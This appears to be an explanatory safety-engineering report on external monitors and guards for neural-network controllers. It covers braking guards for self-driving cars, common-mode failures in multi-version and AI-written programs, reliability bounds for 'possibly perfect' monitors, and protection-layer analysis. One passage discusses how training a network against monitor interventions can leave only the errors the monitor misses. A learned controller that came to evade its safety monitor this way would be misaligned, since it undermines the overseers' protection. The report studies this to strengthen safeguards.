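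The two sides still shared a chip, so a failure of its power supply would stop both. On the rover, both ran the same version of Linux and the same robotics software (the safe side in a stripped-down form), so they could have shared a fault like the one that stopped both NATS servers. On both machines, the monitor and the network also used the same sensor readings. If the lidar wrongly reported a clear corridor, the network would drive on and the monitor would not intervene. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one.

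### Checking against a faulty picture of the world

A second lidar would help the rover, but sensors are only part of the problem when no instrument measures the danger directly. A gauge measures the tank's level, but a self-driving car has to work out the distance to the nearest pedestrian from camera images, radar echoes and lidar points, usually with neural networks.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide what a self-driving car needs to know into a local model, which records where the road, vehicles and people are, and a domain model, which describes how the vehicles and people move. A guard can check the network's planned path using a domain model written by engineers, since braking and momentum follow known physics. The guard's software can be simple enough to verify thoroughly. But the guard also needs a local model, and verifying its software achieves little if that model comes from the network's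 own perception system.

The car in the earlier example brakes at 1 m/s², so at speed s it can stop within distance d if s² ≤ 2d. Suppose it is travelling at 4 m/s and a pedestrian is 6 m ahead, but the perception system misses the pedestrian and reports the nearest obstacle at 50 m. The guard calculates that 16 is less than 100 and approves the command, although the car needs 8 m to stop. The guard's calculation is correct, but it fails to protect the pedestrian because it uses the wrong distance.

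Bloomfield and Rushby criticize several published safety layers for self-driving cars for checking actions against the same local model that the main system uses. One of these layers is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for avoiding dangerous situations.

Perception can fail even when the sensors work. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown, and so never established which way she was moving. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists this crash with three others in which the automation did not detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash barrier in the car's path. It leaves out other fatal crashes that had no public investigation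 report, so the four cases cannot show how common the problem is.

Whether a guard needs machine learning to perceive the danger therefore matters more than whether the controller does. Bloomfield and Rushby give a geofence as an example of a guard that does not need it. A neural network flies a drone that counts as safe while it stays within a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system supplies the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system turns it back at the boundary. Neither system has to recognise anything. The tank's cut-off and the "virtual cages" that keep some robots within a fixed area are guards of the same type.

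Such a guard protects only against the hazard it can measure. A geofence does not detect another aircraft inside the fence, and if the network and the guard get their position from the same satellite receiver, a fault in the receiver gives both the wrong position. For a car in traffic, engineers have proposed four ways to reduce or avoid the dependence on learned perception, and each has a drawback.

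### Simple braking guards

A braking guard uses a simple sensor such as radar to detect when something ahead is too close, then applies the brakes without trying to identify the object. Many cars have automatic emergency braking of this kind, though some versions use machine learning. US rules will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider strong assurance feasible for such a guard within narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

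Bansal and colleagues concluded that a braking guard must detect obstacles and measure their distance, but does not need to identify them. An obstacle's height matters only for deciding whether the car can pass underneath. The changing labels in the Uber crash would not have affected such a guard. For detection, the researchers chose an existing lidar algorithm that groups points by geometry, without machine learning. It processes a scan of nearly 170,000 points in about 40 ms on one core of a small computer.

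Because the algorithm follows fixed geometric steps, they could derive the conditions under which it must detect an obstacle. In simplified form, an obstacle of height y at distance x is always detected if

y ≥ ax + b,

where a and b depend on the lidar. Suppose a is 0.01 and b is 0.1 m. An obstacle 0.7 m tall is then certain to be detected within 60 m. If the car takes 1 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop in 60 m from 20 m/s (72 km/h). For an obstacle only 0.4 m tall, the guaranteed distance falls to 30 m and the safe speed to about 13 m/s (47 km/h). The formula thus turns a limit of perception into a speed limit, which nobody can yet do for a learned object detector.

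Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on recorded sensor data. They tested the whole system in simulation, where they deliberately made the main perception system miss obstacles. The guarantee depends on stated assumptions, including that messages between the parts always arrive complete and on time.

The main objection to braking guards is that they are crude. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the main system identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the guard detects an unidentified obstruction and brakes hard, and a car behind may then hit the vehicle. The main system can avoid some of this braking by choosing manoeuvres that do not trigger the guard, but then its designers have to know how the guard works, and the main system will sometimes reject a better manoeuvre that was also safe.

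A braking guard also leaves many dangers uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report cites a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at junctions. The report also mentions the contrary view that a last-second guard need not understand how the danger arose, because it can only brake or swerve. That is reasonable for choosing a response, but the guard still has to detect the danger, and a forward-facing radar does not detect a car approaching from the side.

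### A second, different perception system

Engineers can also add a second perception system with different sensors, training data or algorithms. It can be simpler than the first because it only needs to put a generous safety margin around each object. In the cardboard box example, it might have made the car change lanes well before emergency braking was needed.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare this arrangement with nuclear power stations, where a limitation system sits between the normal controls and the emergency shutdown system. The limitation system keeps the plant running within safe bounds, which reduces shutdowns, but the safety case relies on the shutdown system. Similarly, a second learned system in a car would make emergency braking rarer, but the safety case would still rely on the simple guard.

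The objection is that nobody can show with more than modest confidence that two learned systems fail independently. Some scenes are hard for any system. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged them several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a case. Deliberate alterations to a scene can also mislead several differently built image classifiers at once. When two systems disagree about what is on the road, the car must either allow for both versions, which causes false alarms, or merge them, which is where the Uber car went wrong.

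Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a different way of merging sensor data. The car would use its current picture of its surroundings to predict each sensor's next reading, and correct the picture when a prediction fails. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanished from view, a slower process would look for an explanation, such as a white truck, hard to see against bright clouds, blocking the view. The car could slow down or change lanes in the meantime. They expect this method to justify only modest confidence, so the car would still need the simple braking guard.

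The robotaxi company Zoox has a second system on public roads, a collision check that uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's planned path is safe to follow (*The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, 2026). A job advertisement, *Manager, Perception Algorithms*, says that the perception for this collision-avoidance system combines geometric algorithms with deep learning, so at least part of it is open to the objection above. The United States has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles (Axios, *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026), so Zoox largely decides for itself how much separation is enough.

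A collision check also leaves other hazards to the main system. In July 2026, Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 robotaxis because one had missed thick smoke in Las Vegas and entered the scene of a fire, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). The recall report filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), identifies the risk as reduced visibility near emergency scenes. A car can't collide with smoke, so even a perfect collision check might have approved the route.

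### Narrower operating conditions

A braking guard is easier to design if it only has to work in conditions that suit it. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing a vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may operate, into much smaller pieces with a separate guard for each. In slow traffic, the guard might be a radar with emergency braking. On an open highway, it might use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and reduce speed gently instead of braking hard. Each guard could then be tuned to give fewer false alarms.

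This requires a selector that recognises the current conditions and activates the right guard. If it mistakes a junction for an open highway, it will activate a guard that was never designed for junctions. The selector is thus a new single point of failure for all the guards, however well engineers have verified them. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the selector to need machine learning in their short 2024 paper, but in their longer report they think conventional software might suffice. They regard the task as simple in both. That may be true of telling a highway from a city street, but heavy rain, roadworks or a closed lane can change the conditions within a few metres.

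The vehicle also needs a fallback for when no guard fits. A car can usually pull over, but few passengers would use a service that stops whenever it meets roadworks.

### Redesigning the site

Owners can sometimes change a system's surroundings so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which has to detect pedestrians and other vehicles on a public street but doesn't need sophisticated perception on a dedicated, isolated track. There, a guard could work from the bus's position and speed. They recommend considering such changes when first deciding what a system is for. This is sensible because a bus route is much cheaper to change during planning than after the vehicles have arrived.

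A separate track takes land and money, and a bus confined to it cannot serve the streets where people live. The guard also depends on the track staying isolated. If a fence falls down and a child walks onto the track, a guard that checks only position and speed will let the bus continue at full speed. The fence therefore needs inspection or its own sensors, just as the enclosure around the revolving drum needs a switch to confirm that it is closed.

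In a factory, a small change to the equipment can keep the monitor independent of neural networks. Suppose that thick foam forms on the liquid in the tank and the float switch settles at the wrong height. The owners could install a camera and train a second network to estimate the level under the foam, but the cut-off would then depend on a network too. Or they could fix a vertical tube, open at the bottom and vented at the top, inside the tank and put the float in it. Liquid enters the tube from below and most of the foam stays outside, so an ordinary float switch can detect the level.

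## The chance that the network and its monitor fail together

The estimate of one overflow a century comes from multiplying one network error a year by a one-in-a-hundred chance that the cut-off fails on demand. It holds only if the cut-off works as well during the network's errors as at other times.

Suppose that thick foam confuses both the network and the cut-off's float switch. Foam is present 5 per cent of the time, and the float fails on one demand in five when there is foam and never otherwise. Tests at random times would show that it fails on one demand in a hundred. But if half of the network's errors happen in foam, the float fails on one in ten of the demands the network actually creates, and the tank overflows once a decade. In general, the chance that A and B both fail is

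P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed),

and the last factor can be much larger than B's overall probability of failure.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In multi-version programming, several people separately write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers once hoped that such programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of that hope.

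Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a separate, heavily tested reference program.

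Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99 per cent of the tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. In one case, programmers checking whether three points lie on a straight line tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37 of the same tests. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since an earlier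 project had already exposed its ambiguities.

Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, and they concluded only that multi-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

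Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Of 69 programs in Python, Rust and Pascal, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of a million tests; if they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Even among pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same tests. Many agents had made the same mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

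Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three. But one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two good ones easily outvote it. Without that program, single programs averaged about 173 failures, so the gain over a typical program was more modest. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

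### Situations that are hard for every version

Programs written independently can still fail together because some situations are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby describe a model of this by Eckhardt and Lee (1985). The model gives each situation a difficulty θ, the probability that a program developed in a certain way will fail in it. If program A fails, the situation was probably difficult, so program B is more likely to fail in it too.

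For example, suppose that one situation in a hundred is hard. Each program has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a hard situation and no chance of failing in an easy one. Each then has an overall probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³, and multiplying gives 10⁻⁶ for both. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times worse. The general formula is

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB),

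where the covariance measures how far the same situations are hard for both programs.

The covariance can also be negative. If foam is hard only for A, a sudden surge is hard only for B, and foam and surges never occur together, then A and B never fail together. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods and showed that using different methods makes the programs less likely to fail together.

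The covariance is difficult to quantify for a particular system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that diversity brings some improvement but no agreement on how much. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that at very high reliability, no feasible test could justify the independence assumption and the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace a test.

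### A safeguard that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance when one of the two systems is very simple. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the primary system was required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and needs no software, so it was simple enough that it might have no design faults.

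Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". A perfect system, in their sense, will never suffer a critical failure from a design fault, however long it operates. They leave out failures from worn or broken hardware, which engineers understand better and can add to the calculation. Assessors can't be certain that a system is perfect, but they can give a probability that it isn't.

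To get a bound, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect secondary system, namely that it fails whenever the primary does. The reactor's protection then fails only if the primary fails on a demand and the secondary is imperfect, so the probability is at most

P(primary fails on this demand) × P(secondary is imperfect).

The primary system's probability of failure can be multiplied by the probability that the secondary contains a fault, but not by the secondary's probability of failure. A hard demand makes the primary more likely to fail, but it can't put a fault into the secondary, because any fault there was present from the start. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, explain this with two urns, one containing all the demands that might occur and the other all the programs that the developers might have written. Drawing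 a difficult demand from the first urn does not affect which program is drawn from the second.

Assessors must still allow for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for these. Their example uses 10⁻³ for failure of the primary, 10⁻² for imperfection of the secondary and 10⁻⁵ for C. The product of the first two is 10⁻⁵, and adding C gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both systems improved to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. British nuclear guidance recommends 10⁻⁵ as the limit for claims about common-cause faults, so better systems alone would not support a stronger claim.

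### The bound for a monitored controller

A tank's network works continuously instead of waiting for demands, so Littlewood and Rushby use rates for this case. The derivation has four steps:

1. A missed intervention during a short time dt requires the network to violate the safety property and the monitor not to detect it.
2. A monitor that misses a violation must have a fault. The probability is therefore no greater than the probability that the network violates the property during dt and the monitor has a fault.
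3. Whether the monitor has a fault does not depend on what the network does during dt, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.
4. Dividing by dt gives a rate of at most fA × pB1, where fA is the network's rate of violations and pB1 is the probability that the monitor has a fault of this kind.

In practice, assessors can only estimate fA and pB1, and their doubts about one may be connected with their doubts about the other. For example, they may think the project team is equally likely to be careful or careless. With a careful team, fA would be 10⁻⁵ per hour and pB1 would be 10⁻⁴. With a careless team, they would be 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and 1.9 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the averages, 10⁻⁴ per hour and 10⁻³, gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. But averaging the two teams' products gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly twice as much, because a bad network and a bad monitor tend to occur together.

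Littlewood and Rushby consider it plausible to treat the two beliefs as independent, because a complex controller and a simple check have so little in common. They account separately for the parts that the two share. The result is

missed interventions per hour ≤ M1 + FA × PB1.

- **FA** is the assessors' average estimate of how often the network violates the safety property, leaving out violations caused by shared parts.
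- **PB1** is their probability that the monitor has any fault that could make it miss a violation, again leaving out shared parts.
- **M1** is the rate of missed interventions caused by whatever the network and monitor share, such as a level gauge or a computer.

PB1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, not its probability of failure on demand. A monitor that would miss only one violation in a million still counts as imperfect, and the bound is pessimistic because it treats such a monitor as though it missed them all. Evidence for a low PB1 comes from a simple design, a precise specification, a machine-checked proof and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby thought values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, though they admitted that nobody had experience of assessing them. A single failure in testing would invalidate the claim of a low PB1, and the monitor would have to be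 replaced.

For the tank, suppose that FA is 10⁻⁴ per hour, or roughly one violation every 14 months, PB1 is 10⁻³ and M1 is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The bound is then 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Shared parts contribute about 90 per cent of it, so the owners gain little by improving anything else:

| Change | Bound per hour | Average time between missed interventions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 104 years |
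| Network violates the property a tenth as often | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 113 years |
| Monitor a tenth as likely to have a fault | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 113 years |
| Shared parts cause a tenth as many missed interventions | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 570 years |

Even an M1 of 10⁻⁶ per hour is hard to achieve. If the network and monitor read the same gauge, and it sticks unnoticed during filling once in 20 years, M1 is already 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Proving the monitor's program correct cannot bring the bound below that, but adding a separate float switch would.

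### Unneeded interventions

A network without a monitor can't suffer an unneeded intervention, so the monitor introduces this risk. The matching bound is

unneeded interventions per hour ≤ M2 + FB2 × PB2.

PB2 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it act without cause, and FB2 is how often the monitor would do so if it had such a fault. M2 covers shared parts, such as a gauge that reads too high.

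This formula does not include FA, so it can set a stricter requirement for the monitor. A fault that causes missed interventions does harm only when the network violates the property, perhaps once a year, whereas a fault that causes unneeded interventions can do harm at any time during normal operation. A faulty monitor that has not been tested might shut the valve every hour, so FB2 would be 1 per hour. Keeping FB2 × PB2 down to 10⁻⁶ per hour would then require a PB2 of 10⁻⁶, a thousandth of the value used for PB1. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that failure-free tests could bring FB2 down to about 10⁻³ per hour, and a PB2 of 10⁻³ would then be enough.

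How much this matters depends on what each kind of failure costs. Suppose an overflow costs £10 million and a needless shutdown costs £10,000, and that M2 is also 10⁻⁶ per hour. Missed interventions then cost the tank's owners up to £96,000 a year on average, and unneeded ones cost about £175. If both kinds of failure cost the same, as they might in an aircraft close to the ground, unneeded interventions would account for nearly two thirds of the total risk.

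### Later refinements

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) later addressed a weakness in the argument for protection systems like Sizewell B's by dropping the assumption that the assessors' beliefs are independent. In their method, assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95 per cent confident that the primary system's probability of failure is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 per cent confident that the secondary's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85 per cent confident that the combination fails on fewer than one demand in 10⁸.

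The method gives no information about the remaining 15 per cent of doubt. In the worst case the protection would fail on every demand, so the assessors' average estimate could be as high as 0.15. Littlewood and Rushby accept that the method doesn't give an average, but think its confidence bounds could still be useful within a larger safety case.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with a different problem. A long series of successful tests might mean that a program is perfect, or only that its failures are extremely rare. In earlier work they had found that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite series need not increase confidence in perfection. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", a probability of failure on demand below some small number ε. With pB now the probability that the simple system is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

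P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

If the simple system is quasi-perfect, the combination fails no more often than the simple system does, which gives the term in ε. If it isn't, the argument again assumes that the simple system fails whenever the complex one does. For example, a reactor's protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. An ε of about 10⁻⁴ would give a 99 per cent chance of no failures in 100 demands.

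With an ε that large, however, having two systems gains little. If pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, almost all of it from ε. If ε were 10⁻⁶, the bound would fall to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Quasi-perfection also depends on which demands occur. A program that fails only in foam may be quasi-perfect in a tank where foam is rare but not in one where foam is common, whereas a perfect program is perfect in both. A monitor whose demands come from a network may therefore stop being quasi-perfect when the network is retrained, because retraining can change those demands.

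### Estimating a network's failure rate

The derivation does not depend on how the controller works internally, so it also applies to neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on it when they argue that a "possibly perfect" guard could support very strong claims for a system that contains AI. They limit this argument to guards that do not themselves use machine learning, such as a drone's geofence.

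The owners still need a value for FA. To support 10⁻⁴ per hour at 95 per cent confidence, they would have to observe about 30,000 hours of operation without a violation. Observing one tank would take more than three years, but 1,000 simulated tanks would take 30 hours even at normal speed. The simulation must reproduce real demand patterns in their real proportions. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the estimate holds only if the future resembles the past, so the testers must also rule out software updates and slow changes such as data accumulating in memory. Each retraining of the network counts as a software update.

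Operating data can also come to differ from the training data, which *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) calls distribution shift. If a new customer starts drawing liquid from the tank in sudden large batches, the network might violate the property every 100 hours instead of every 10,000. FA would rise to 10⁻² per hour and the bound to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one missed intervention in about ten years.

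The owners do not have to know FA precisely, because they can put a pessimistic value into the formula. They can also check that value in service by counting how often the monitor acts. An alarm a little below the trip point would give more data, since the level would reach it more often. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such early indicators, which reveal a failing assumption in the safety case before anyone is hurt. If the count rose after a change of customer, the owners would need to recalculate.

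### A perfect check of an imperfect sign

PB1 covers only whether the monitor checks its property correctly, not whether the property is a good one. The weakness of the A340's low-fuel warning was its choice of property. Littlewood and Rushby considered widening "perfection" to include this choice and decided against it. A property is a model of the outside world, and a model may work well in one situation and badly in the next. How well the property fits the real danger therefore has to be measured as reliability, the proportion of dangerous situations it reveals.

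Violations that the monitor's signal fails to reveal can easily outweigh the monitor's own faults. Suppose that the float switch indicates the tank's level reliably except in foam, and that its signal fails to reveal one in a hundred of the network's violations. These add 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ missed interventions per hour, ten times as many as FA × PB1 and as many as the shared parts add. The proportion missed depends on how many of the network's violations happen in foam, which brings back the problem that the idea of perfection was meant to avoid.

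### When a better network makes the vehicle less safe

Many safety arguments multiply the network's crash rate by the share of would-be crashes that the monitor misses. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied how the monitor's coverage, the share of would-be crashes it prevents, changes as the network learns. They suspected that training would remove the errors that are easy to catch and leave the hard ones.

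Researchers trained a network to drive a car in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor stayed the same throughout. It used lidar, a sensor the network did not have, and conventional software to track obstacles and trigger emergency braking. The tests covered 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

Each network first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed each drive with the monitor running, but let the monitor brake only during the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise an early false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the crash by accident. The table gives the results with twice the normal number of vehicles on the road.

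| Training stage | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

The monitor made every network safer, but between stages 2 and 5 the car's crash rate with the monitor rose by 18 per cent, even though the network's crash rate without it fell by 26 per cent. This happened because the share of crashes that the monitor missed grew from 25 to 40 per cent. In normal traffic the two changes nearly balanced, and the crash rate with the monitor rose by only about 4 per cent.

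Averaged over all traffic levels, the car at stage 5 crashed 0.174 times per kilometre with the monitor. A prediction that assumed coverage had stayed the same since stage 2 would have been 0.107, which is 39 per cent too low.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen, and don't claim that it is common. Their network was immature and, even at its best, crashed about once every two or three kilometres. The experiment also left out accidents caused by unneeded braking, because the monitor could brake only when a crash was imminent. Such accidents might have been numerous, because in the heavier traffic the monitor raised false alarms at up to 1 per cent of safe moments, and the simulation ran at ten steps a second.

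A similar concern predates its application to neural networks. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines debugging, which makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

Terrosi and colleagues proposed repeating the experiment with better-trained networks and many training runs, to find out how often coverage falls. Those results still seem to be missing. They also asked whether using the monitor's alarms during training would make the loss of coverage worse. This matters to the tank's owners if they penalise interventions during training, because the penalty discourages the errors that the monitor catches and does nothing about those it misses.

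Coverage can fall without making the system less safe. Suppose a network makes ten dangerous errors in a decade and the monitor catches nine. If retraining removes exactly those nine, coverage falls from 90 per cent to zero, but the tank still overflows once a decade. Safety gets worse only if the number of missed errors rises, so the owners should track that number in simulation as well as coverage. If retraining makes the network err a twelfth as often, as it did for the rover, overflows may not fall by the same proportion.

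Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the network and monitor together after every change to the network. This requirement removes much of the convenience of an external guard, but less of it is lost if the monitor is designed for the worst possible command. The tank's trip point of 9.80 m allows for a fully open valve, so the cut-off works in time whatever a retrained network commands, provided the float and valve behave as assumed. The owners would still have to check that the new network hasn't changed those conditions, since it might, for instance, fill the tank in short bursts that create more foam.

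## How many other safeguards a monitor can replace

Once the tank's owners have estimated how often the network and its monitor will fail together, they have to decide which other safeguards to install, and the monitor may let them leave one out. In the process industry, engineers often decide this using layer of protection analysis, a method from the US Center for Chemical Process Safety. It multiplies the frequency of each dangerous fault by the failure probabilities of the safeguards against it.

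### From a tolerable accident rate to a risk reduction

Specialists in the plant's design and operation carry out the analysis at a workshop, by filling in a table. For the tank, they would:

1. name the accident, an overflow, and the highest frequency the owners will tolerate;
2. list every initiating event that could cause it, with a frequency per year;
3. multiply each frequency by the probability of failure on demand of every safeguard that could stop that event, entering 1 for a safeguard that could not;
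4. add up the results and compare the total with the tolerable frequency.

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the example of a pressure tank whose existing safeguards allow dangerous overpressure once in 833 years, while the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years. Adding a function that fails on one demand in 20 reduces the rate to once in 16,667 years.

Suppose that the neural network causes one dangerous demand a year and that the owners will tolerate 10⁻⁴ overflows a year. The safeguards must then reduce the risk by a factor of

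1 / 10⁻⁴ = 10,000.

The target has to be chosen. According to Lundteigen, the offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. The limit for each event that could cause such a loss is typically ten times stricter, or 10⁻⁵ a year. Applying that limit to overflows would raise the tank's factor to 100,000.

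Many countries also expect owners to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is disproportionate to the benefit. If an overflow costs £10 million and happens 10⁻⁴ times a year, it costs £1,000 a year on average. On financial grounds alone, few owners would spend £50,000 a year on a further safeguard.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry, grade safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the strictest.

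| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probabilities apply to functions that have to act less often than about once a year, and the hourly rates apply to functions that act more often or all the time. The tank is on the borderline, with one demand a year, and Lundteigen uses probabilities for a similar case.

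If a badly trained network needed the cut-off every day, the right measure would be its failure rate per hour. The tank would overflow within a day of the cut-off failing, so overflows would happen about as often as cut-off failures. To keep overflows to 10⁻⁴ a year, a single cut-off would have to fail no more than 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is near the strict end of SIL 3.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete function, such as shutting the inflow when the tank reaches 9.80 m. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, points out that the standard does not treat the level as a property of a system or component, so a certified float switch does not by itself give the cut-off a SIL. The level also determines how strictly engineers must design the hardware, develop the software and follow procedures. Lundteigen explains that failure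 probabilities alone cannot guide this work, because they leave out some kinds of failure and depend on uncertain data.

The tank could in theory get its whole factor of 10,000 from one function on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. But the first edition of IEC 61511, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), tells process plants to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because that performance is so hard to achieve and maintain. Two functions that each fail on one demand in a hundred are more practical. That figure lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen would apply the stricter level.

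The probability of failure on demand also depends on how often the owners test the function. If hidden faults disable it λ times a year and the owners test it every T years, a fault stays hidden for T/2 years on average, so the probability is about λT/2. With one such fault every 50 years and a test every year, this is 0.02 × 1/2 = 10⁻². Testing only every four years would raise it to 4 × 10⁻², and the tank would overflow four times as often.

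### Which safeguards count

A device can be reliable and still earn no credit. Kenexis, a safety consultancy whose president helps to develop IEC 61511, refers to seven criteria for an independent protection layer, the term for a safeguard that the analysis may count. Two of them concern reliability. For the tank's monitor, the other five mean roughly the following:

- Its purpose must be to prevent this particular accident. An unfamiliarity alarm would not qualify, because it responds to unusual inputs and not to a rising level.
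- It must be independent of the fault that starts the accident and of every other safeguard.
- Somebody must be able to test it and check the records.
- Nobody should be able to tamper with it, for example by changing the trip point from the network's computer.
- The owners must review any change that could affect it. Retraining the network is such a change.

Suppose the monitor meets all seven, runs on its own computer with its own level sensor, and fails on one demand in a hundred. The other safeguards are independent too.

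| Monitor's probability of failure | Other safeguards | Overflows per year | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10⁻² and 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | No, ten times too many |
| 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² and 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ | Yes |

A monitor credited with 10⁻² therefore replaces one safeguard, and the owners need only one other. If it is credited with only 10⁻¹, because it is part of the ordinary control system, they still need two more at 10⁻², so it replaces none. They could make one of the two cheaper, since 10⁻¹ would be enough for it. Combinations that come to exactly 10⁻⁴ pass, but they leave no margin for error in the estimates.

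Faults outside the network can also overfill the tank. Suppose the inflow valve sticks open once in 20 years. The monitor works by shutting that valve, so it is useless against this fault and counts as 1. The other safeguard shuts a separate valve in the supply pipe.

| Initiating event | Times per year | Monitor | Separate shutdown valve | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network error | 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
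| Inflow valve sticks open | 0.05 | 1 | 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | | | | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |

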